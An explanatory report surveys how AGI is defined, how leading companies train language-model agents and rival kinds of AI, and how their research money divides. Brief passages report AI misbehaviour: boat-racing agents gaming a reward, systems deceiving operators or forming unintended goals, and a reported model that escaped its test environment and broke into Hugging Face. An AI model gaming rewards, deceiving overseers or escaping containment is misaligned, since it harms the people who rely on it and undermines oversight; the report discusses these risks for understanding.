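# Are the leading AI companies building the kind of AI that could become dangerously general?

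## What would make an AI dangerously general, and which kinds of AI are in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as broadly capable as a person. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind (now part of Google) all started out aiming to build it. These companies' best-known products are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, image or sound in a very large body of mostly human-made data. Further training, plus software that lets a model act repeatedly, turns the model into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and reacts to the results.

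Some researchers fear that agents of this kind will escape human control once they become general enough. Others expect the danger to come from a different kind of model, or from laboratories outside the big companies. Still others doubt that present methods will produce general intelligence at all, however capable the agents become. These researchers do not always mean the same thing by "general" or "dangerous".

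### Breadth, skill and autonomy

The phrase "dangerously general" combines three separate properties: breadth of competence, level of skill, and autonomy (acting without a person's direction). AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than any scientist can, but it does nothing else. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost anything a user could type, but did most of it about as well as an unskilled person. A thermostat acts all day without supervision, and nobody considers it dangerous.

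A team at Google DeepMind has tried to rate AI systems' skill and breadth separately. Their paper *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), presents a grid with five levels of skill and two degrees of breadth, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
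| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

The paper rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise its rating. These tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Being able to do physical work makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it. The paper rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as "emerging", but that rating is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

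"AGI" can still mean very different things. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, use it for a general system at the competent level, roughly that of a median human. They think current models already outperform people in many respects but aren't general enough to qualify, so the first AGI would be superhuman at many things from the start. Aguirre's "full" AGI matches or beats top experts at essentially all cognitive work, which no single person does. Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system that could achieve more on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could in ten years.

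Breadth is the hardest of these properties to define. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must pass. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and proposes a list of mental abilities to test instead. The simple division of AI into narrow and general has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, describes an alternative with five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

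Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that generality should not be inferred from test scores. They think a general system must cope with novelty and changing goals, and a high score may show only that its developers trained it on similar material. They also make a weaker, economic argument, citing an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That figure is weak evidence about generality because it depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

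Morris and Aguirre differ on autonomy. Morris and colleagues treat it as a choice about how AI is used, and they give it a separate scale that runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. More capable models make the higher steps practical, but a company could build an AGI and keep it on a lower one. They expect the risks to change as capability increases. Below the expert level of AGI, they expect most harm to come from what people do with the system. They place the extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly at the virtuoso and superhuman levels.

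Aguirre includes autonomy in his definition of AGI, which he reads as "autonomous, general and intelligent". He thinks the danger lies in systems that have high levels of all three, because that combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them entirely. He wants governments to ban such systems, though one can accept his account of the danger without supporting a ban. He wants companies to build "tool AI" instead, meaning powerful systems that do not combine high levels of all three.

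In practice, an AI's autonomy depends partly on how it is set up and partly on its ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on its surroundings and tools. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has far less effect on the world than one that can execute trades worth millions. They therefore grade an agent's power to change its environment separately from its autonomy, and add a further scale for how complex a goal it can handle. Working unsupervised also takes reliability, so a company that only improves its model's accuracy also makes it better able to work alone. Aguirre calculates that an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At 99.5% per step, it would finish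 nine times in ten.

### Generality and goals

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition applies to any goal, so a very intelligent system in this sense could have harmless aims or terrible ones.

So the question about the companies has two parts, which are what kind of model can become general and what kind, once general, would pursue goals that people do not want. A type of model can be likely to become general but unlikely to pursue such goals, or the reverse.

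In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer on alternatives to language models, describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents steered boats in a racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. They were pursuing a different goal from the one the designers intended, but they weren't dangerous because they could only steer boats.

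Language models look like the reverse case, at least before companies train them heavily by reward. They are broad, and they learn first from human writing. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that such a model starts out fairly close to one that developers can adjust to be honest, helpful and harmless. He thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when these models reached the market before systems that learn from a blank slate. This is an informed opinion, but nobody has yet built a blank-slate system broad enough to test it.

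A Go program's goal is to win, because its training rewarded winning. A chatbot gets its goal for a given task from the user. But Aguirre says a system can also form goals of its own that are only loosely related to its training, and that good behaviour does not prove it has the values its makers wanted. He also expects a handful of companies to gain enormous power even if every system does exactly as its owner asks. Unwanted goals are therefore only one source of danger, though probably the one where the type of model matters most.

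### How companies build a language-model agent

Suppose a shopping site charges customers twice when they press the "pay" button quickly, and its owner wants an AI agent to fix the bug.

Building such an agent starts with pretraining, a long stage in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. The network consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. This is repeated a huge number of times. Aguirre puts the total for models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetical operations; if everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds nonstop, that would take around a billion years. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of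 text and more than a billion images for Claude Opus 5.

Most of the breadth comes from this stage. The data contain the results of countless different tasks, and a network cannot predict them well without learning something about how to do those tasks. By the end it has learned a good deal about payment code and its common faults. But it only continues text. Given the shop's bug report, it might well produce a second bug report, because bug reports often follow one another on the internet.

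Developers then have people judge the model's answers, and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give the kind people prefer. AI systems now do a growing share of the judging. This training turns the model into an assistant. Given the same report, it explains that the site is probably sending two payment requests and suggests a few lines of code to block the second. It has not run any code, so the suggestion may be wrong.

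Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes next. The model practices on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly code and mathematics. For example, developers might supply thousands of broken programs, each with automatic tests. The model writes a repair and the tests run. A pass earns a reward, which makes the steps that led to it more likely next time, and a failure earns nothing. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, so how well it matches the shop owner's goal of having customers pay once depends on how good the tests are.

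Transformer credits this kind of practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining. The practice also now takes a lot of computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have started to match and overtake general pretraining in computing use over the past year.

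Finally, developers connect the model to tools and memory and run it in a loop. The weights normally stay fixed after this point. An ordinary program, the scaffold, gives the model a goal, a list of tools such as a file editor and a command line, and a record of everything so far. The model writes a command. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the record, and the model reads the updated record and writes the next command.

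In the shop's case, the agent searches the code for the payment function, reproduces the double charge, edits a file and runs the tests, which show that refunds have stopped working. It tries a different edit, the tests pass, and it submits the repair with a short explanation. On a longer job, it can keep notes in a file and read them later, and the scaffold can have a second copy of the model check the first copy's work. Developers often train the model further to use such tools and scaffolds well.

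A language model gets its autonomy from the loop, and models have recently improved a lot at tasks that rely on it. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 improved most over Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long-running knowledge work.

### The rival kinds

Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that this recipe will not reach human-level AGI in its current form. They distinguish evolutions of the recipe, such as larger working memory or learning that continues during use, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture. The distinction is blurry because language models and several of the alternatives already share parts.

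A world model predicts what will happen next, especially as a result of the system's own actions. Developers train it largely on video and other records of the physical world, and some want it to predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel. An agent could use a world model to try out a move in simulation before making it. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes from a written prompt, but agents in those scenes can so far do only simple things for a few minutes.

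In reinforcement learning from scratch, a system starts with a task and a reward and learns from its own attempts, without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way and beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against. The same method worked for several games, but learning chess did not automatically make the system better at anything else.

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, often a language model, with explicit symbols and rules that a program can manipulate. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs builds them, argues that a language model can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new concepts on its own. The company's early demonstration, a design for a strong and flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing, is weak evidence for this because Claude Opus 4.8 gave Transformer's journalists a design that looked similar.

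Some researchers design algorithms that copy how brains learn, in the hope that machines will also need little data and power. Existing AI already has some overlap with the brain, since a standard reinforcement learning method that Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s later proved to describe the brain's dopamine system. Marblestone is calm about language models but thinks that an AI built on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous".

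## What the leading companies spend their research on

No leading AI company publishes a breakdown of its research by type of model, but the available evidence clearly suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and the main Chinese developers all put language models at the centre of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic also want those models to take over much of AI research. Several of these companies run smaller projects on other kinds of AI, and a handful of start-ups have raised a few billion dollars to try methods they expect to achieve more than language models.

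### How outsiders can tell

A company's stated goal reveals little about its method, since two firms can both aim for AGI while one trains language models and the other simulates brains. Companies also change their labels to match what is fashionable. Transformer reports that Alexandre LeBrun, who runs the world-model start-up AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

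Financial filings are more reliable, because companies that mislead investors in them risk legal penalties. Anthropic had to publish a 335-page prospectus in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so estimates of its spending rest largely on leaked or privately shared documents. But filings group costs by purpose, not by kind of model. Anthropic's research costs cover training, experiments and its own use of Claude, and the company does not disclose how it divides its computing power among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

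Computing power, or "compute", is a good measure of how much effort a company puts into AI but a poor guide to what kind of AI it is building, since the same chips can train a language model, a video generator or a robot. A company with many chips may also do little frontier research. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier models.

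A company's hiring can show that it is interested in a research area long before it has a product, but not how much it spends there. A list of released models leaves out failed experiments and unfinished work, and it may count one model twice. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are variants of the same underlying model.

Research papers can also be misleading. In a 2017 paper, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google's best-known AI work at the time was in reinforcement learning, so someone reading its papers that year would have had little reason to pick out the transformer paper as the most important. OpenAI later turned the transformer into a mass-market product.

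### The field in 2017 and 2020

Before chatbots became popular, people trying to build AGI used a wide variety of methods. For the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2017 *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Seth Baum tried to list every active AGI project. He searched the field's main journal and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic programme.

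Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider search that included a database of companies, a code-sharing site and suggestions from readers. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from the wider search. When they applied the new method to 2017, they found 70 projects, 57 of which were still active in 2020.

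Neither survey counted language-model projects. Both recorded each project's institution, country, goals, size and attention to safety, but not its type of model. The project names still give some idea of the variety. They include Soar and ACT-R, which are computer models of how a mind is organised; NARS, a system for reasoning from incomplete knowledge; and Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 and which relies on common-sense facts written by hand. Two of the four largest projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, studied the brain. Even the entry for OpenAI does not mention language models, although the company had published GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shortly before data collection began in June 2020.

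The surveys probably understate how much work was already going into deep learning (the use of large neural networks, as in language models), the approach that later won. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. They explained that deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results. Counting projects also gives a hobbyist's web page the same weight as DeepMind. Their survey classed a project as "large" if it had about 50 or more full-time staff. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, though far from all of them do research.

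### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI mainly works on its GPT series of language models, which it increasingly trains to work as agents. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI has since announced that it met the first target, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). It describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

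OpenAI could still move away from language models despite its 2028 target, because an automated researcher might discover a better kind of AI. Its human researchers are also looking for one. The company recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, away from Google DeepMind to study new architectures. The hire shows that OpenAI takes the possible limits of the transformer seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the company doubts language models themselves. A network with a new architecture would still be a language model if it learned by predicting human text.

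OpenAI has also trained video generators, under the name Sora. It is hard to estimate how much of its research goes into them. Epoch AI estimates that training took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for Sora Turbo, and between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for the language model GPT-4o. Sora Turbo could therefore have taken anywhere from a fiftieth of the computation used for GPT-4o to ten times as much.

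Anthropic has a narrower range of products, nearly all of them versions of Claude. Its legal purpose as a public benefit corporation is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced A.I." for humanity's long-term benefit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded from the company's October prospectus that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve AI systems with less and less human help. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. That is his paraphrase, and he is a critic of the company's approach to risk, but it fits with what Anthropic has published elsewhere.

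Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. At first, staff wrote all the code themselves. Later they copied snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents edit whole files. Agents can now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The next stage, dated with a question mark, is "closing the loop", when agents could become capable enough to build and train models themselves. Anthropic warns in the piece that this might make it easier for people to lose control of AI. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models.

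OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have much the same plan. Both expect language-model agents to speed up AI research, and both would presumably use whatever kind of AI those agents found worked best.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has the most varied research of the large American developers. Its main project is Gemini, a family of language models that also handle images, sound and video. At the start of 2025 the company announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", and Genie 3 is part of that effort. Its Gemini Robotics models, introduced in March 2025, adapt Gemini to take in camera images and produce robot movements, so this side project builds on Gemini instead of competing with it. The company also develops AlphaFold and similar tools for science.

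Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems less sure than Altman or Amodei that the main line of research will be enough. He thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. That would be a good reason to keep several lines of research going, but the company has recently lost people who could have led them. David Silver, who ran its reinforcement learning research from 2013, left in 2026 to found a start-up, and Shazeer went to OpenAI.

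Google also funds language models outside DeepMind's budget. It has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more.

Until 2025, Meta's chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, the best-known critic of language models among senior industry researchers. He argued for years that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI, and he now works on world models at AMI Labs. Before he left, Meta had gathered its main AI work into a group called Superintelligence Labs. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

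Meta remained interested in other methods after LeCun left. The company developed V-JEPA 2, a world model that let a robot move objects it had never seen, and in 2025 it hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's work on simulating the world. Brooks works at Superintelligence Labs on building models that generate several kinds of media.

### xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

xAI's main product is the language model Grok, and its founder, Elon Musk, describes its purpose as understanding the universe. It also makes image and video generators. Epoch AI reckons that it probably ranked fifth among AI developers in compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since expanded its data centres quickly, but Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for capacity through 2029. Much of that new computing power will therefore go to Claude.

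Microsoft now trains its own large language models, but it was backing OpenAI's work before then. In 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI with the explicit aim of developing AGI, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues. It owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024, and it sells OpenAI's models through its Copilot assistant and its cloud service. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays in the service of people. Its side projects include models that generate video-game environments as someone plays, though Transformer describes this work as being at an early stage.

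In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all work mainly on language models, and DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI. MiniMax also has a substantial video business. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that a single video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the compute MiniMax used to train the models it released in 2025. The true share could be much lower or higher, since the paper's estimate of that model's cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to count all of an AI company's research as research on language models.

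Companies that are catching up also have a reason to copy the leaders. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, can save a follower many experiments, but it works best if the follower is building the same kind of model.

### How the money and computing power divide

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The $5 billion estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter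 of the year, so the $5 billion is approximate.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of this went to final training runs, the runs that produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million, and all three numbers fall within Epoch AI's ranges. Adding the other models brought the total to about $500 million, or roughly a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute.

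OpenAI spent the other nine-tenths on experiments, basic research, AI-generated training data, and models it never released. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
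| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments' share of computation is probably smaller, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Even so, the pattern limits how much anyone can learn from the models a company releases. In 2024, OpenAI could have spent $500 million on a completely different kind of AI, as much as it spent on the final training of all its released models, without having a product to show for it. Nothing suggests that it did, but the published figures cannot rule it out.

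Spending has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total.

According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, for training, research and internal use. In November the company disclosed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*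 (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, about four times Anthropic's annual rate of spending in early 2026.

Anthropic has also published figures on its own use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI developers report regularly on how they allocate compute. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The week ran from July 13 to July 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. One week may not be typical, and compute is an imperfect measure of safety research, some of which needs more thought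 than processing power.

### Money for other methods

The start-ups betting on other kinds of AI have far less to spend. By mid-2026 AMI Labs and Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had each raised a little over $1 billion. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded to build world models, had raised $1 billion that year. Another world-model company, Odyssey, had recently raised $310 million, and the neurosymbolic company Unreasonable Labs had raised $13.5 million. These sums total about $3.3 billion.

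Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify because it has told the public almost nothing about its method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. He has argued that the years of simply scaling up are over and that AI needs new research ideas. Counting his company as a rival to language models would nearly double the total, to about $6.3 billion.

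At its early-2026 pace, Anthropic spends at least $11.9 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. That is about 3.6 times what the five start-ups raised in total, or nearly twice the total if Safe Superintelligence is included.

However, the start-ups' funding has to last several years and pay for salaries, data and offices as well as chips, while Anthropic's figure covers a single year and leaves out salaries. If the five start-ups spread their $3.3 billion evenly over three years, they would have about $1.1 billion a year for everything, and Anthropic's research compute alone would be about 11 times that.

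The gap is much larger when we compare the money each side has raised. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, about 43 times as much as the five start-ups. But it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so this ratio mostly reflects what investors expect of the company rather than how much research it has done. The 11-to-1 figure is probably the fairest of the three, though it covers only one of the large developers. Adding OpenAI and Google would widen the gap considerably.

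None of these ratios accounts for side projects inside the large companies. Google's spending on Genie, for example, funds world models but appears in the accounts of a company that works mainly on language models. Google could easily be spending more on world models than some of the start-ups have raised, but it does not publish the figure.

A large budget does not show that a method will work, either. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were among the four largest AGI projects of 2020, and both have since ended without producing an AGI. The figures do show where the most computing power is going. The table below lists each company's main line of research, its other projects, and what the company says it is trying to build.

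| Company | Main model type | Side bets | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Language-model agents (GPT) | New architectures; video generation (Sora) | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Anthropic | Language-model agents (Claude) | Safety research, about 6% of research compute in a sample week | Responsible development of advanced AI |
| Google DeepMind | Language models that handle several media (Gemini) | World models (Genie); robotics; tools for science | AGI |
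| Meta | Language models | World models (V-JEPA 2); media generation | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Language models (Grok) | Image and video generation | Understanding the universe |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's language models and its own | Generated video-game environments | "Humanist superintelligence" |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax | Language models | Video generation at MiniMax | AGI, in DeepSeek's case |

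## The view that scaled language-model agents are the dangerous kind

Many people think the leading AI companies could build dangerously general AI without changing course, because the language-model agents that already take most of the companies' research money will become dangerous if they keep improving. People who hold this view include some who run the companies and some who want the companies to stop, and they disagree sharply about what to do.

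On this view, learning to predict human data makes a model broadly capable, training by reward makes it skilled and persistent, and tools let it act on the world. Customers pay for work that needs no supervision, so companies make their agents more autonomous. AI that helps with AI research then speeds up the other steps. Each of these has already happened to some extent, but the conclusion holds only if most of them go much further.

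### How the argument works

The best-established part of this view is that language models already handle a wide range of tasks. A model that learns from human writing might still stop at roughly human ability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even a pure imitator could overtake people, because many copies can run at once and exchange information very quickly. Nobody has yet seen imitation alone surpass people across the full range of tasks.

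Training by reward can take a system past human ability, as AlphaZero showed in chess, but a computer can always check who has won a game. Language-model agents have also improved most where results are easy to check. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, measures agents by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's own set of tasks, this length is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work.

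The gap may be much wider than that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. That does not explain all of the difference, so applying results from checkable tasks to ordinary work is still largely extrapolation.

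Tools let an agent do more with its skills. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could now run an organisation entirely remotely, so an agent with internet access can do a great deal. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model trained for cybersecurity escaped its test environment, and its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face through nine vulnerabilities. Whatever caused this behaviour, it showed that such agents can already affect systems well outside a chat window.

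Some researchers expect teams of agents to become general sooner than any single model. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical argument for this in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*. If a single model learns a problem with D dimensions (roughly, the number of things that can vary) from N examples, its error scales as N^(−1/D). If a router instead divides the work among K specialist agents, and the hardest specialist job has only d dimensions, the error scales as K × N^(−1/d).

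For example, with D = 20, d = 5, K = 10 and a billion examples, the formulas give about 0.35 for the single model and 0.16 for the team, where lower is better. With a million examples, the single model does better, at 0.50 against 0.63. The proof assumes that the router always picks the right agent and that the single model finds none of the problem's structure on its own. Large networks do find some, so the team's real advantage is probably smaller. The paper's early examples of such systems include Claude Code and Codex, which are built on language models, so its argument is about how to arrange these models and gives no reason to replace them.

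The economic step rests on how much money there is to gain, since pay for labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output. An agent that needs a person watching it saves only part of a wage, so companies have a reason to remove that person. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries therefore favours more autonomous systems. Companies are clearly spending on agents, but it is less certain that customers will let agents do important work alone, because one mistake could cost more than supervision would.

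The last step is a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI found only a small increase on its own similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The loop seems to have started in at least one company, but any prediction of how far it will go is an extrapolation.

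### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has built its safety plan on a version of this view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. They define that paradigm as using more computing power and data, turning them into ability through learning and search, and developing algorithms that use them more efficiently. Their definition also includes tools and scaffolds.

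They consider two ways they could be wrong. First, progress could nearly stop before AI became able to cause severe harm. They respond that more computing power, more data and better algorithms have brought steady gains, and they cite a study finding that shortages of electricity, chips or data were unlikely to stop the growth by 2030. Second, a new paradigm could replace the current one. They think this unlikely because companies have put so much money and expertise into present methods, have little reason to fund riskier ones while these keep working, and see no mature alternative. But they accept that rising costs would make a cheaper method more attractive.

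The definition is broad enough to include most rivals to language models. A world model trained on huge amounts of video would qualify, and the researchers give a Go program trained by reinforcement learning as an example. The alternatives they name are systems that hardly learn and digital copies of human brains. They could therefore be right about the paradigm even if language models turned out to be a dead end.

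The assumption is also partly practical, since nobody can write a detailed safety plan for a technology that does not exist yet. If progress stalled, much of the plan would become irrelevant, but much of the danger would also go away. They say that if a new paradigm took over, they would have to rethink the plan fundamentally.

A further assumption is that AI will surpass the best people. The researchers looked for a principled argument that it would stop at their level and did not find one. AI has clearly passed that level in chess. The top program in 2024 was rated 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score 98.8% against the best player in history.

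Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, Inc. Russia reported. His earlier estimate was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He would accept that a system had reached this level if it passed tests of all those tasks and teams with full access to its workings could not find a weak point after months of searching. He expected full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

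Legg's estimate covers AGI by any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. His colleague Demis Hassabis has also shortened his timeline. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Progress with agents contributed to his confidence, although in April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. He has said he uses urgent language partly to make governments pay attention.

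Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, went further in a post on November 22, 2026, concluding that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He wrote that such research is "much less intellectually demanding" than proving the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published a proof of the hypothesis that he found with Claude. In the longer extracts in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang argued that to succeed in other fields, models had needed specialist knowledge, context and know-how rather than more raw intelligence.

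Wang's inference from mathematics to AI research is doubtful. Alpöge's proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every line. But AI researchers often have to choose between slow, expensive experiments, and no program can determine in advance which are worth running. CzechCrunch also reports that Alpöge directed the search over about six weeks, although Claude supplied the mathematical arguments and a key idea.

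Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. But he called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He said Mark Zuckerberg wants every laboratory, including Meta's, to use most of its computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement.

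### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees with the builders about where the companies are heading but thinks they should fund something else. He and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would generate theories to account for its data, then use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer.

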